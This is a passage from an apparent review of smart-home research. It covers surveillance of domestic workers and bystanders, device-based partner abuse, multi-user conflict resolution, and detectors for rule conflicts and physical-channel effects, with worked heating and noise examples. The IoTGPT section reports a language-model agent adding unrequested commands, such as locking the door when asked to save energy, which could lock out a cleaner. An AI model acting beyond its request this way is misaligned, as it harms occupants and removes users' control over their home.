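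Many workers also saw benefits. A recording could settle a dispute about what had happened with a child, and one worker in a heavily guarded home said the cameras made her feel safe. Their objections were often about secrecy and the lack of any limits they had agreed to.

Workers said their agencies usually sided with employers and offered no help with privacy. Contracts used vague terms such as "CCTV" that could cover cameras with sound detection. Several workers felt unable to refuse a job with intrusive monitoring because they might lose their income, their visa or future placements. Workers in that position would probably also find it hard to complain about other devices, such as heating that leaves the kitchen cold, but the interviews focused on cameras and speakers and did not cover this.

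Albayaydh and colleagues studied how monitoring in Jordanian homes changed. They analysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the original group. Jordan introduced a data protection law in 2023. In 2022 employers mostly justified cameras as a safety measure. By 2025 some also cited the law, arguing that it did not prohibit cameras in their own homes. The researchers call this a compliance paradox, because employers were using a law meant to protect privacy as another argument for monitoring.

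Workers had sometimes questioned the cameras in 2022, but in 2025 they more often described adjusting their behaviour to them. The evidence for this change comes from very few people, since the study interviewed only seven domestic workers in 2025, three of whom were new to it. The change also coincided with an increase in the number of devices. The finding about the law matters for home agents because a protection that nobody enforces inside the home may mainly help the person who already controls the devices.

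In a study of Chinese apps, He and colleagues compared the privacy policies of 49 apps with their settings, which they worked through as a new user would. None of the apps offered privacy controls for bystanders. Nineteen of the policies explained how to share data with other users, usually household members, but none treated those people as bystanders with interests of their own. An average policy would take an adult roughly an hour to read, and a cleaner would first have to find out which app the household used.

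Thirty-six of the apps could operate cameras and 27 could control door locks. A lock can keep someone in or out as well as record when they pass, but this study examined only privacy. Similarly, the two studies of domestic workers drew on a combined 76 interviews with workers, employers and others, nearly all about being watched or recorded. By contrast, Zeng and Roesner's trial of shared physical control covered seven households.

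### Devices as a means of controlling a partner

In an abusive relationship, an agent that does what the account holder wants can harm their partner. Zeng and Roesner cite reports of abusers who harassed their partners by operating devices remotely and passed this off as automatic behaviour. A home agent would make that excuse more believable, because it can change the heating or the lights without a specific command. It could also search hours of camera footage for an abuser.

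Using household devices to abuse a partner is misuse rather than a side effect, but it still affects which protections are worth having. A limit that an abusive account holder can switch off does not protect the partner, and notifications that help roommates understand what the devices are doing could show an abuser where the partner is. Zeng and Roesner did not design their app to withstand a determined abuser.

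### Kratos+ and automated negotiation

When two people want different things from one device, something has to decide between them. Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2022), in *Who’s Controlling My Device?*, built a system called Kratos+ that uses people's roles and priorities to settle such conflicts. It works in four steps:

1. Each user enters their demands and restrictions in an app.
2. A server translates these into policies, written in a formal language that software can compare.
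3. A policy manager looks for conflicts and resolves them, taking each user's role and priority into account. It then produces a final set of policies.
4. An execution module applies the final policies to the devices and their apps.

The researchers call the third step negotiation, but the software does it automatically and the users do not have to bargain with one another.

In a simplified example, the account holder wants the house at 16 to 18 °C during the day, the lodger wants 17 to 20 °C and the partner wants 19 to 21 °C. Any temperature from 17 to 18 °C suits both the account holder and the lodger, so the system doesn't need to rank them. No temperature suits both the account holder and the partner, so ranking them only determines whose preference the system follows. If the account holder ranks higher and the system strictly follows priority, the partner gets at most 18 °C.

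Under a strict ranking, unlike a weighted sum, the size of a person's loss makes no difference. The partner gets 18 °C whether he finds it slightly chilly or cannot sleep. The account holder would probably set the ranking, as she would set the weights in the overnight calculation.

Sikder and colleagues tested Kratos+ on devices from three manufacturers' platforms, using 337 policies that included 231 conflicting demands and 69 restrictions. (Their list of contributions says 309 policies.) The system resolved all the conflicts and detected all five threats in the test. In a separate usability study, 43 people rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average. The success rate does not measure fairness, because a resolved conflict can still leave someone worse off, such as the partner at 18 °C.

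Before designing the system, the researchers surveyed 72 people who had smart devices or were interested in them. Eighty-nine per cent reported having to revisit their settings after someone else in the household changed them, and 75 per cent wanted automatic negotiation. All 72 wanted restricted access for guests. The participants were between 16 and 44 years old, and they answered mainly as owners or future owners. A guest might have agreed not to control the locks but asked for some control over the temperature of the room she sleeps in.

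### What people want when routines clash

*A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines* (Zaidi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system should respond when two routines give the same device different commands. In one example, a fire alarm routine unlocks the front door when it detects smoke, and another locks it at 9:00 every evening. If smoke appears at 8:59, the second routine may lock the door just as someone is trying to get out. Engineers have ways to detect such conflicts in advance, but detecting one does not determine which routine should take priority.

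In another example, a holiday routine keeps a security camera on for a week, and a second routine starts a five-minute recording when someone approaches and then turns the camera off. After a single visitor, the camera could therefore stay off for the rest of the holiday.

Simple rules do not handle all such cases well. If the latest command always takes priority, the door locks during the fire and the camera stays off. If the earlier routine takes priority, both cases turn out well, but the door stays locked when a fire starts at 9:01. Giving safety routines priority would fix that, but someone would have to decide which routines count as safety routines and whose safety they protect.

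The researchers catalogued the strategies that commercial and experimental systems use, including changing whether and when a command runs. They then presented scenarios to 197 people who owned or were interested in owning smart devices. No strategy satisfied people in every context, and participants often based their expectations on personal values. A language model could in principle account for context, although how well models handle several users at once is a separate question. The model would also have to choose whose values to apply if the routines belonged to different people.

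The survey measured the satisfaction of owners and potential owners. If the account holder's energy-saving routine clashes with the lodger's heating routine, a strategy that pleases the account holder might be the one the lodger likes least.

### Who can register a preference

Kratos+ needs a policy from each person whose wishes it takes into account. Alamdari and colleagues' considerate agent needs an estimate of what each person values. Both approaches work best if everyone affected can make their preferences known, but a cleaner, an infant and a neighbour would have difficulty doing so.

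The cleaner wants the kitchen at 18 °C while she works, but she could enter this in a system like Kratos+ only if the household gave her an account. She would also have to know that the agent might lower the heating on Thursday. If she learned of it only when the room got cold, she could complain to the account holder, who saves money by keeping it cold. Cobb and colleagues found that device owners may refuse to accommodate other people's privacy concerns, or may do so only after hearing a specific objection that they consider valid. If owners treat complaints about temperature the same way, the account holder would decide whether the cleaner's discomfort is a good enough reason to turn up the heating.

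Some ways of objecting do not require an account. One drawing from the focus groups shows a red switch by the front door that turns off every connected device. An ordinary dial on the kitchen radiator would serve the cleaner better, if the agent could not override it. Her contract could also guarantee a minimum temperature. Workers in the UK study made similar suggestions about recordings, such as contract terms requiring employers to delete footage when a job ended. But a contract helps only if the worker can enforce it without losing the job.

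Suppose the partner's sister comes to stay with her six-month-old baby. The baby cannot enter a policy, so an adult has to do it. One of the Chinese apps has a family health function that lets a user submit other household members' personal data with their consent, which an infant cannot give. The mother would probably choose a sensible temperature, but as a guest she might not have access to the thermostat. If the account holder alone represented the baby, she would be weighing the baby's warmth against her own energy bill.

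Some cameras detect crying, which could help, but a baby may cry from hunger as easily as from cold, so crying alone would not show whether the agent should turn up the heating. The same camera would also record how long the nanny took to respond, and this kind of monitoring troubled some of the workers in the UK. A minimum temperature for any room where a baby sleeps would protect the baby without anyone having to interpret its cries, although the agent would still have to identify the room.

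The neighbour can state her preference, but she is not a user of the house's system and has no role or priority in it. The agent could send her a schedule of when the extractor fan will run so that she could object beforehand, but the schedule would also tell her roughly when the lodger showers. Many of the people Cobb and colleagues studied imagined resolving such tensions by talking to the owner, and this may be the neighbour's best option. However, she first has to work out where the noise comes from, and by then it may have woken her several times.

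## When automation rules conflict

Stored rules can cause problems in combination even when each works as intended. Telephone engineers called this problem feature interaction when they ran into it in the 1980s, as companies added services such as call waiting and call forwarding. Suppose a customer has both services and someone rings her while she is on the phone. Call waiting should play her a tone, and call forwarding should send the caller to another number, but the exchange can't do both with one call. In another well-known case, a parent bars calls from the home phone to a certain number, but a child gets through by ringing a friend whose phone forwards calls to that number.

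Masahide Nakamura and colleagues applied the idea to networked household appliances in the 2000s. They distinguished services that clash over one appliance from services that clash through their effects on the surroundings, as when one heats a room that another is cooling. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) lists many names now used for the problem, including "interference threats", "rule interactions" and "multi-app coordination". It defines a conflict as an undesirable situation that arises from using one or more devices at the same time and place, but doesn't specify who has to find it undesirable.

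Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications* that residents combine smart-home apps from different developers, so nobody can resolve conflicts between the apps during development. A telephone company, by contrast, could at least test its own services together before selling them.

### How one rule interferes with another

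*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) defines rule conflicts precisely enough for a program to look for them. The program, HomeGuard, checks Samsung SmartThings apps, each of which usually contains one or more automation rules. A rule is defined as R = (T, C, A), where T is its trigger, C its condition and A its action. Two rules R₁ and R₂ conflict if A₁ interferes with T₂, C₂ or A₂. All three kinds of interference can happen in the example house.

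One rule's action can trigger another rule. For example, the account holder has a rule that sets the heating to 22 °C at noon, when electricity is cheap, and the lodger has one that opens the window when the house reaches 21 °C. The heating therefore triggers the lodger's rule, and the account holder pays for heat that escapes through the window.

One rule's action can also change whether another rule's condition holds. Many systems have a shared setting, such as one for Home or Away, that rules can read and change. When the account holder leaves for work, a rule changes the setting to Away. Another rule turns on the heating when the main bedroom falls below 18 °C, but only if the setting is Home. Her partner is still asleep in that bedroom, and it stays cold because the setting is now Away.

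Finally, two actions can contradict each other. When the front door locks, one rule opens the window if the house is warm, and another closes it if the air outside is cold. On a cold evening after a hot day, locking the door can send the window both commands.

Chi and colleagues divide these cases into seven types. Alhanahnah, Stevens and Bagheri also define seven classes for their detector, IoTCOM, in *Scalable Analysis of Interaction Threats in IoT Systems* (2020), but the two lists only partly overlap.

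| HomeGuard type | What happens | Nearest IoTCOM class |
|---|---|---|
| Covert triggering | One rule's action triggers another rule | Action-trigger |
| Self-disabling | A rule triggers another that reverses its action | Action-action (conflict) |
| Loop triggering | Two rules trigger each other and give opposite commands | Self-coordination |
| Enabling condition | One rule's action makes another's condition true | Action-condition (match) |
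| Disabling condition | One rule's action makes another's condition false | Action-condition (no match) |
| Actuator race | The same event leads two rules to give one device opposite commands | Action-action (conflict) |
| Goal conflict | Two devices work against each other | None |
| None | The same event leads two rules to give the same command | Action-action (repeat) |
| None | Opposite events lead to the same command | Exclusive event |

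A self-disabling conflict can look like a broken device. Suppose one rule turns on the air conditioner when the partner's bedroom reaches 26 °C, but another turns it off when the house draws more than 3 kilowatts. If starting the air conditioner takes the house over that limit, it stops at once and the partner stays hot. Chi and colleagues found this conflict between two real apps, It's Too Hot and Energy Saver. Rules can also form dangerous loops. If lights come on below 30 lux (a measure of brightness) and go off above 50, they may flash continuously, which could cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

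IoTCOM's definitions cover chains of rules of any length. In an example from Alhanahnah and colleagues, a sensor detects that the living room is bright, so an app switches off the overhead light and a lamp. Another app turns the lamp back on when the overhead light goes off. The sensor then detects the lamp's light, and the cycle repeats.

IoTCOM has no class for goal conflicts, because its action-action classes cover only pairs of rules that command the same device. If one rule turned on a heater and another opened a window, IoTCOM would report the pair only if one rule's action affected the other's trigger or condition.

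### Finding a conflict step by step

The two rules that run when the front door locks show how conflict detection works. The account holder's app opens the window if the indoor temperature is above 24°C, and the lodger's app closes it if the outdoor temperature is below 18°C.

HomeGuard extracts rules from the apps' source code using symbolic execution, which follows every path through a program while treating unknown inputs, such as a temperature reading, as symbols. Each path that ends in a device command gives one rule. The event that started the path is the trigger, and the tests along the way form the condition. In a trial, HomeGuard correctly extracted the rules of 124 out of 146 SmartThings apps. The researchers then extended it to handle some device types and functions that it had not recognised.

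The code does not show which window each app controls or what temperatures the users chose, so HomeGuard collects these settings when someone installs an app. If both apps send opposite commands to the same window, the pair is a candidate. The program then combines the triggers and conditions of the two rules:

- the front door has just locked
- t > 24
- u < 18

A solver might return t = 25 and u = 12, which means both rules can run at once and conflict. If the account holder adds the condition u ≥ 18 to her rule, no value of u satisfies both rules, so they can't conflict.

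HomeGuard tests whether one rule interferes with another rule's condition by combining the effect of the first rule's action with that condition. For the cold bedroom, the combined constraints are "setting = Away" and "setting = Home", which cannot both be true, so the Away rule disables the heating rule.

Chi and colleagues ran a similar pair of window rules on a SmartThings system. The window opener's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order.

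HomeGuard uses the JaCoP constraint solver, while other detectors, including IA-Graph, use SMT solvers. Trimananda and colleagues criticise IA-Graph because it does not check whether apps can ever reach the conflicting state. A solver's answer of 25 °C indoors and 12 °C outdoors shows only that a conflict is logically possible. If the house never gets above 22 °C, the two window rules will never clash. Model checking can avoid some of these false alarms, because it explores only the states that the model can reach.

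HomeGuard shows its findings to the person installing the app, who can keep the app, delete it or change its settings. The researchers doubt that any program could tell which interactions a household wants, so they leave this choice to people. In the example house, the warning about the Away setting would reach the account holder but not her partner, who has the cold bedroom.

A home agent can take actions that are not written into any app. If it sets the heating to 22 °C at noon, it triggers the lodger's window rule just as the stored rule did. The agent's commands are not listed in advance, so a detector would have to treat each one as A₁ and compare it with the stored rules just before the heating receives it.

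### Delays and simultaneous rules

Most early conflict detectors assumed that rules run one after another and take effect immediately. Yu and Liu's *TAPInspector* (2021) dropped that assumption and found nine new types of conflict. In one example, a rule turns on a curling iron ten minutes after its owner comes home, and another turns it off when she leaves. If she leaves again within ten minutes, the iron turns on in an empty house.

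Platforms add delays beyond those users choose. IFTTT, a service that connects apps and devices, usually takes a minute or two to detect a trigger and occasionally takes 15 minutes.

Rules can also conflict because physical conditions change slowly. Suppose the heating comes on below 10 °C, the window opens above 20 °C and the heating goes off above 26 °C. As the room warms, it reaches 20 °C first and the window opens. Cold air then keeps the temperature below 26 °C, so the heating stays on. A detector that ignores how slowly a room warms up will miss this conflict, because it treats the window opening and the heating stopping as simultaneous.

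The other seven types are:

- two scheduled commands run in the wrong order
- one rule interrupts another's action before it finishes, such as a video upload
- a delay changes whether a rule's condition holds when the rule finally acts (four types)
- one rule cuts the power to a device that another rule needs

Yu and Liu reproduced all nine types on two commercial platforms. Their tool, TAPInspector, uses model checking to test whether bad states can occur and whether good ones eventually do. For example, a fan that a rule turns on for 15 minutes should eventually stop. Checking one set of test apps as a single model took 49 minutes. Splitting the model into independent parts and merging equivalent values reduced the time to about 48 milliseconds.

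TAPInspector found 533 violations among 1,108 apps, but none of them occurred in anyone's home. The researchers assembled the apps into 204 partly random groups and chose the users' settings at random within sensible ranges. They also inserted delays into some rules and misconnected some devices on purpose. Of the 533 violations, 188 were duplicated or contradictory commands, which earlier tools already looked for. (The paper's counts for the separate types add up to 540 in its table and 531 in its text.)

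The researchers checked 30 of the groups by hand. In those groups, 88.6 per cent of the rules that the tool flagged were part of a violation, and the tool flagged 86.4 per cent of all the rules that were part of one. Many of the errors arose because the researchers did not know what was plugged into the switches and sockets the apps controlled.

### How common conflicts are

Trimananda and colleagues collected 198 official SmartThings apps and 69 from third parties, and examined them in pairs. At least two researchers read the code of each pair independently and settled any disagreements by discussion.

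| What the two apps share | Pairs that could interact | Pairs with a conflict | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device | 1,438 | 829 | 57.6 |
| A physical effect, such as light or movement | 325 | 294 | 90.5 |
| A global variable (the Home or Away setting) | 1,081 | 124 | 11.5 |

The percentages are high partly because the researchers had already excluded most combinations of apps. The 267 apps form 35,511 pairs, and the 1,247 conflicts in the table are about 3.5 per cent of those.

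In 632 of the device conflicts, the apps could set one device to incompatible values. The other 197 involved an app that relied on its own outdated record of a device. In the example house, an app might turn on the extractor fan when the bathroom is humid and record that the fan is on. If the lodger then turns the fan off with a different app, the first app still has it recorded as on, so it does nothing the next time the bathroom gets humid.

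The figure for physical interactions depends heavily on the assumption that each device was close enough to affect the other app's sensor. The researchers made this assumption because they could not know where people put their devices. A robot vacuum cleaner that sets off a burglar alarm counts as a conflict, although in some homes it would never pass the motion detector. They also counted pairs in which one app turns a light on and another turns it off when nobody is moving, an arrangement many households would want.

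The researchers then built a model checker, IoTCheck, which runs the apps' own code on simulated devices. It found about 96 per cent of the conflicts, including 38 device conflicts that the researchers had missed when checking by hand. The 96 per cent excludes all physical interactions, for which the tool only gives a warning, and several apps it could not run. IoTCheck was much less useful for showing that a pair was safe. It confirmed that 101 pairs sharing a device had no conflict, but did not finish checking 396 others that the researchers had also judged harmless.

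All these figures measure possible clashes between apps, not harm in homes. The researchers had no data on which apps people actually install together. They also note that the danger depends on the home, for example on whether a socket left on by a conflict powers a toaster or an LED light.

The study also judged each pair by whether the apps could still do what their developers or users intended. By that standard, two apps that work together to keep the lodger's room at 14 °C do not conflict.

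### Explaining and repairing conflicts with a language model

Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, use a language model to find conflicts, explain them in plain language and propose repairs. The model works from a knowledge graph, a database that here links rooms, devices, rules and physical effects. One of their examples has three rules. A robot vacuum cleaner starts on a schedule, a motion detector in the hall marks somebody as present, and the front door unlocks in the daytime when somebody is present. The vacuum cleaner can therefore unlock the door of an empty flat. The graph contains a link that is missing from the rules, which is that the vacuum cleaner sets off the motion detector.

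SHACR can propose changing a rule's trigger, condition, action or priority, but it is not allowed to delete rules. It applies a repair only after the user approves it, and then checks the pair of rules again.

The researchers tested the system on 203 rules in 70 simulated flats, and 88 of those rules were involved in a conflict. They reported an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rules that conflict with the share of conflicting rules that the system flags, and has a maximum of 1. The language model scored 0.59 when it had only the text of the rules and 0.79 when it also had the graph. Adding seven worked examples to its instructions raised these scores to 0.66 and 0.95. The researchers also rebuilt two older methods from published descriptions. These methods, which compare rules without a language model, scored 0.54 and 0.49.

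The 0.95 is probably too favourable. Four of the seven examples targeted the kinds of false alarm the system had raised on these same rules, and Marghalani and colleagues say its perfect record on false alarms is likely optimistic for real homes. The improvement from the graph is more convincing, because the language model and the rules stayed the same. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and newer ones might do better from the text alone, although no model can tell from a rule's text which socket the camera is plugged into.

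Without the worked examples, SHACR missed 15 of the 31 conflicts in which one device affects another through the environment, such as a heater that causes a window to open. It missed only 4 of the 38 conflicts between contradictory commands. The environmental conflicts matter most to a lodger or a sleeping partner, who feels the temperature even without knowing about the rules.

The evaluation tested only detection, so it does not show how often the repairs work or whether people understand the explanations. The check after a repair looks for contradictory commands to a shared device, so it could not confirm that a repair had stopped the vacuum cleaner from unlocking the door. Whoever uses the dashboard also approves which rule gives way, even if that rule is someone else's.

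### Two rules that wake the night-shift worker

Rules that don't conflict can also harm someone through their combined effect. In the example house, one rule opens the window at eleven every weekday morning to air the rooms. Another runs the extractor fan for half an hour from eleven. The fan blows out through the wall just below the window. Suppose the partner wakes if the noise in his bedroom goes above 40 decibels. The fan reaches 32 decibels there with the window closed, and the street reaches 35 with the window open and the fan off. With the window open and the fan on, the noise reaches 46 decibels and wakes him.

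HomeGuard would not report a conflict. The rules control different devices, they have no conditions, and each is triggered by the time of day, which the other's action cannot change. HomeGuard does check noise for goal conflicts, but it looks for actions with opposite effects, and here both actions make the bedroom louder. IoTCOM would not report the pair either, because the rules share no device and neither affects the other's trigger or condition. TAPInspector's new types do not apply because delays are not the cause. SHACR's graph includes temperature, humidity, light, airflow and smoke, but not sound.

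In all these systems, noise matters only if it affects a device or another rule. Trimananda and colleagues found 21 pairs of apps that could interact through sound, but no conflicts among them. In those pairs, the app with the sound sensor only recorded the sensor's readings, so noise could not disrupt it.

A detector could catch the problem if somebody added a 40-decibel limit for the bedroom during the partner's sleeping hours. Given that limit and the three noise levels, a solver would find that the two rules break the limit at eleven. But neither rule contains the limit, and the software has no other source for it.

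The partner could instead put a sound sensor in his bedroom and add a rule that stops the fan when the noise passes 40 decibels. HomeGuard would then report his new rule as part of a self-disabling conflict, because the fan's own noise would cause it to be turned off. Whoever was installing the rule would have to decide whether to keep it.

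## Effects that travel through heat, air, light and sound

The fan and the window woke the night-shift worker through the air in his bedroom, and neither rule covered sound. A physical channel is a property of the surroundings, such as heat, light, sound or humidity, through which one device affects another device or a person. Two devices can share a channel even if they come from different makers and exchange no messages.

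Program code contains little information about these channels. If one app contains the command "switch on" and another the trigger "temperature above 24", a program that compares the two finds nothing in common. The first app may not even identify its device as a heater, since a smart plug accepts the same commands whether it powers a heater, a lamp or a fan. The code also leaves out the size of the room and the distance from the heater to the thermometer. Engineers have tried to get this information from app descriptions, physics and measurements in real houses.

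### Finding channels in app descriptions

*On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) identifies physical channels from developers' short descriptions of their apps. Its system, IoTMon, extracts each app's trigger and action from its code, then picks out keywords from the description and groups those with similar meanings, such as "lights" and "bulbs". IoTMon found 217 keywords for the 185 official SmartThings apps and sorted them into 16 groups. The seven groups that were physical channels covered temperature, humidity, light, motion, location, smoke and water leaks, but not sound.

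IoTMon links two apps into a chain if the first app's action affects a channel that the second app's trigger depends on. For example, a timer that turns up a thermostat can set off an app that switches something on when the room gets warm. IoTMon also links apps through shared settings such as Home or Away. It found 162 different chains among the 135 apps it could use.

To estimate which chains are dangerous, IoTMon turns each one into a list of numbers, with one number for each channel or shared setting. Temperature has the value 15 and humidity 30, and a minus sign marks a trigger. An app that runs a humidifier in response to temperature therefore becomes (−15, 30), followed by zeros. The system does the same for the triggers and actions inside single official apps, which it assumes are safe, and sorts these into clusters. The risk of a chain that lies outside every cluster is

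risk = minimum over all clusters of (distance to the cluster's centre − the cluster's radius)

A chain inside a cluster has a risk of 0, so the score measures how much a chain differs from what official apps normally do, not how it would affect anyone in the room. In the highest-scoring chain, a heater's smoke sets off a carbon monoxide detector, which then changes the home's mode.

IoTMon flagged 48 chains, and Ding and Hu judged 37 of them to be risky when they checked by hand. Some errors came from the app descriptions. IoTMon matched 124 of the 135 apps to the right channels, but it assigned an app described as "Put the Internet to work for you" to location and "coffee after shower" to humidity.

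Ding and Hu were mainly concerned that burglars might turn on a heater remotely so that another app would open a window. They suggest adding a condition that lets the window open only when a sensor detects somebody at home. This would help keep burglars out, but in the example house the window could still open on a cold day and expose the partner or the lodger to a draught.

### Modelling the strength of an effect

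IoTMon treats a channel as either present or absent, so it counts an oven as heating a thermometer even if the reading barely changes. Ding, Hu and Cheng addressed this in 2021 with IoTSafe, which tests devices in a running home to find the interactions that actually occur. IoTSafe also predicts risky situations and disables unsafe device states, according to *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024), which applies deep learning to the same problem.

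Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* that a sensor reading alone does not identify its cause. If a sound sensor responds while the air conditioner and the dryer are both running, IoTSafe cannot determine whether one was loud enough to trigger it or both were needed. Its predictions also become inaccurate when someone moves a portable heater.

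Their own system, IoTSeer, uses a separate physical model for each effect of each device. The model has an on or off state and an equation for how the effect spreads. For sound, the equation is

level at x metres = level at 1 metre − 20 · log₁₀(x)

so the level falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Sounds L₁, L₂ and so on combine as

total level = 10 · log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …)

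IoTSeer uses the standard diffusion equation to model heat from an appliance such as an oven. It assumes that heaters and air conditioners, which move air around, affect the whole room evenly. The models also account for one channel affecting another, because warm air can hold more water, which changes a humidity sensor's reading.

The researchers fitted the models to a real house with 14 devices, six sensors and 39 popular apps. They spent seven hours running the devices one at a time and recording what the sensors measured. The system estimates distances from the strength of radio signals, with an average error of 22.8 per cent.

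The sound sensor in this house responds at 55 decibels. The air conditioner produces 62 decibels at one metre but, by the formula, only 51 at the sensor, which is 3.5 metres away. The washing machine reaches 50 decibels at the sensor and the dryer 53. None of the three is loud enough to trigger the sensor alone, but together they reach 56 decibels. Three apps then turn on a light, turn on the television and phone the user.

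IoTSeer checks two kinds of policy. The first forbids unintended effects, such as a robot vacuum cleaner triggering an app meant to unlock the door for a person. The software infers which effects are intended from each app's description and sensor, and the user can correct the result. The second sets rules for particular devices, such as not opening the window while the heater is on.

Temperatures and times vary continuously, so a model checker cannot check every possible state. IoTSeer instead simulates the house with the apps starting at various times and calculates how close each run comes to breaking a policy. It uses the result to choose the next starting times, and stops when it finds a violation or has made 100 attempts. The search takes about 21 seconds for one policy and four apps, and it can miss violations.

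IoTSeer found 16 violations, and the researchers reproduced all of them in the house. They estimate that IoTMon would have found two of these and raised 18 false alarms, and that IoTSafe would also have found two. This comparison favours IoTSeer, because 14 of the 16 broke its policies on intended use, which the older systems could not express. The results also depend on the layout of one house. When the researchers moved two sensors and the television, three of the channels behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared.

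### People without a sensor

IoTMon and IoTSeer trace a physical effect only as far as another sensor. In the test house, the sound of the air conditioner alone causes no violation because it reaches the sensor at only 51 decibels. It would reach someone sleeping one metre away at 62 decibels, but IoTSeer would give the same result whether or not anyone was in the bed.

IoTSeer also removes an effect from its model if the sensors in the house do not register it. The researchers list the robot vacuum cleaner as affecting only the motion sensor. It was presumably too quiet or too far away for the sound sensor to detect, but a person in the same room would have heard it.

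The study's researchers checked whether someone cooking and exercising would disturb the sensors, and found no detectable change. They count an effect as unintended if a user does not want it. So if the account holder installs an app to cool the house, the cold counts as intended, even in the lodger's room.

Some of the device policies could protect a sleeper. One requires the lights to stay off while the home is in sleep mode. IoTSeer found a violation in which the air conditioner cooled the room and another app responded to the cold by turning on a light. But the policy depends on a single mode for the whole home, so it would not protect the partner when he sleeps after his night shift, because the home is then set to Away.

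An engineer could use the same equations to protect him by treating his pillow as a sensor with a threshold of 40 decibels. By the formula, the air conditioner would have to be at least 12.6 metres away to keep its noise below that level, although a wall between them would reduce the distance needed. Someone would still have to tell the system where and when he sleeps and how much noise he can tolerate.

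### Later systems

Many newer detectors still leave out physical channels. Marghalani and colleagues compare ten systems published between 2019 and 2025, and only four of them model effects on the environment. Their own system, SHACR, includes these effects in its graph, but the graph has no separate entry for a person who feels them.

*From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including residents. It simulates a home with seven devices and uses older language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to play a person operating the devices. The program then checks ten rules, one of which requires the temperature to stay within a set range when people are at home or asleep. This rule protects anyone in the house, including people who gave no command.

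The temperature rule's protection depends on the system detecting that someone is home. The simulation has one setting for this, which can be home, sleep or away. If it switches to away when the account holder leaves, the rule no longer applies to her partner upstairs. Another rule, in its formal version, requires the heater to be off whenever nobody is present, however cold the house is. If the sensors miss the cleaner, following this rule would leave her without heating.

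### A bedroom that cools slowly

Heat also differs from light and sound because it takes time to build up or escape. Suppose the home agent turns off the heating at nine in the morning, when the partner's bedroom is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C. A simple model of the room is

T(t) = T_out + (T₀ − T_out) · exp(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, T_out is the temperature outside and t is the time in hours. The time constant τ is the time in which the difference between indoors and outdoors shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original value. If τ is 20 hours, the formula becomes

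T(t) = 20 · exp(−t/20)

The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines propose 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population during cold seasons in temperate or colder climates. The bedroom falls below that after about 2.1 hours, shortly after eleven, and is at 13.4 °C by five in the afternoon, when the account holder finishes work. The partner, who sleeps during the day, therefore sleeps for almost six hours in a room colder than 18 °C.

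A check made when the agent sends the command would find nothing wrong, because the bedroom is still at 20 °C. If the program repeated the check every few minutes, it would notice the problem soon after eleven, provided that the bedroom had a thermometer. To catch it at nine, the program would have to calculate how long the heating can safely stay off:

longest time off = τ · ln((T₀ − T_out) / (18 − T_out))

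This gives 2.1 hours at 0 °C outside and 4.5 hours at 10 °C. In a draughtier room with a time constant of 10 hours, the limit at 0 °C is about an hour. The program therefore needs a weather forecast and a measurement of how fast the room cools. It could estimate the time constant from past temperatures, much as IoTSeer fits its models to readings from a house.

Warming the room again also takes time. Suppose the heating at full power could eventually hold the room 30 °C above the outside temperature. If the account holder turns it on at five, the model predicts that the bedroom will take six and a half hours to return to 18 °C. In reality, the air would probably warm sooner than the walls, so the partner might feel some relief before then.

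### IoTGPT and the noisy air conditioner

Language-model agents can have similar gaps in their knowledge of physical effects. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, from January 2026, describes a prototype, IoTGPT, that turned on an air conditioner for a user who wanted a cool and quiet room. IoTGPT breaks a request into smaller tasks, translates them into device commands, and adjusts the settings to the user's preferences.

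To learn those preferences, it uses an ontology, a structured description of how commands affect the home. The ontology covers air quality, brightness, humidity, noise, temperature and security. In the researchers' test homes, it linked noise to the television and the vacuum cleaner, but linked the air conditioner only to temperature, humidity and air quality. The ontology therefore gave the model no basis for weighing the air conditioner's noise against its cooling.

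The researchers propose adding side effects to the ontology. That would help the user in their example, who wants both cool air and quiet and has to choose between them. But if the air conditioner cooled the account holder's study and kept the lodger awake next door, the agent would also need to know the lodger's preferences and have some estimate of how much sound passes through the wall.

IoTGPT tests its commands in a virtual home before sending them to the real one, and the model corrects any that the platform would reject or that fail to run. A command that chills an occupied bedroom would pass this test because it is valid. The user can also review the commands, but she may not know what they will do in someone else's room.

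The IoTGPT prototype sometimes adds commands that nobody requested. In tests with four language models and no stored experience, between 8 and 22 per cent of tasks included at least one command that was not in the reference answer. When told to save energy if nobody was at home, IoTGPT also locked the door. The researchers regard many of these additions as potentially useful, and some households might welcome this one, but it could lock out a cleaner who had stepped outside with the rubbish.

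During the user study, a participant reported that a different agent had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100. The researchers suggest a built-in safeguard that caps the volume at a safe setting, such as 50. This would prevent the most extreme jumps in volume, but a setting doesn't correspond to a fixed decibel level, so the same number could be quiet on one television and loud enough to wake a neighbour on another.

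### The room that reached 40 °C

A command that never runs can also cause physical harm. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) cites a failed automation that heated a room to 40 °C as evidence that homes need safety checks. Its source is *A WARNING*, a January 2021 post by a user called LowRange on the SmartThings community forum.

LowRange, a SmartThings user, had automations to turn off a heater and turn on a fan, but neither ran during a SmartThings fault. LowRange woke to find the room at 40 °C and hundreds of dollars' worth of seedlings dead. LowRange reported no injury or fire, but feared the heater could have burned the house down. The post is one person's account of a malfunction, not of a conflict between rules or a side effect of a working system.

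Knox would not have prevented this, because it checks routines in advance and assumes that the hub and the devices never fail. A program that checked each command before running it would not have helped either, since the command to turn off the heater never arrived. A thermostat built into the heater could have turned it off without a message from the hub. Similarly, one person who replied to the post connects only devices that would be safe if they ran, or failed to run, unattended for 24 hours.

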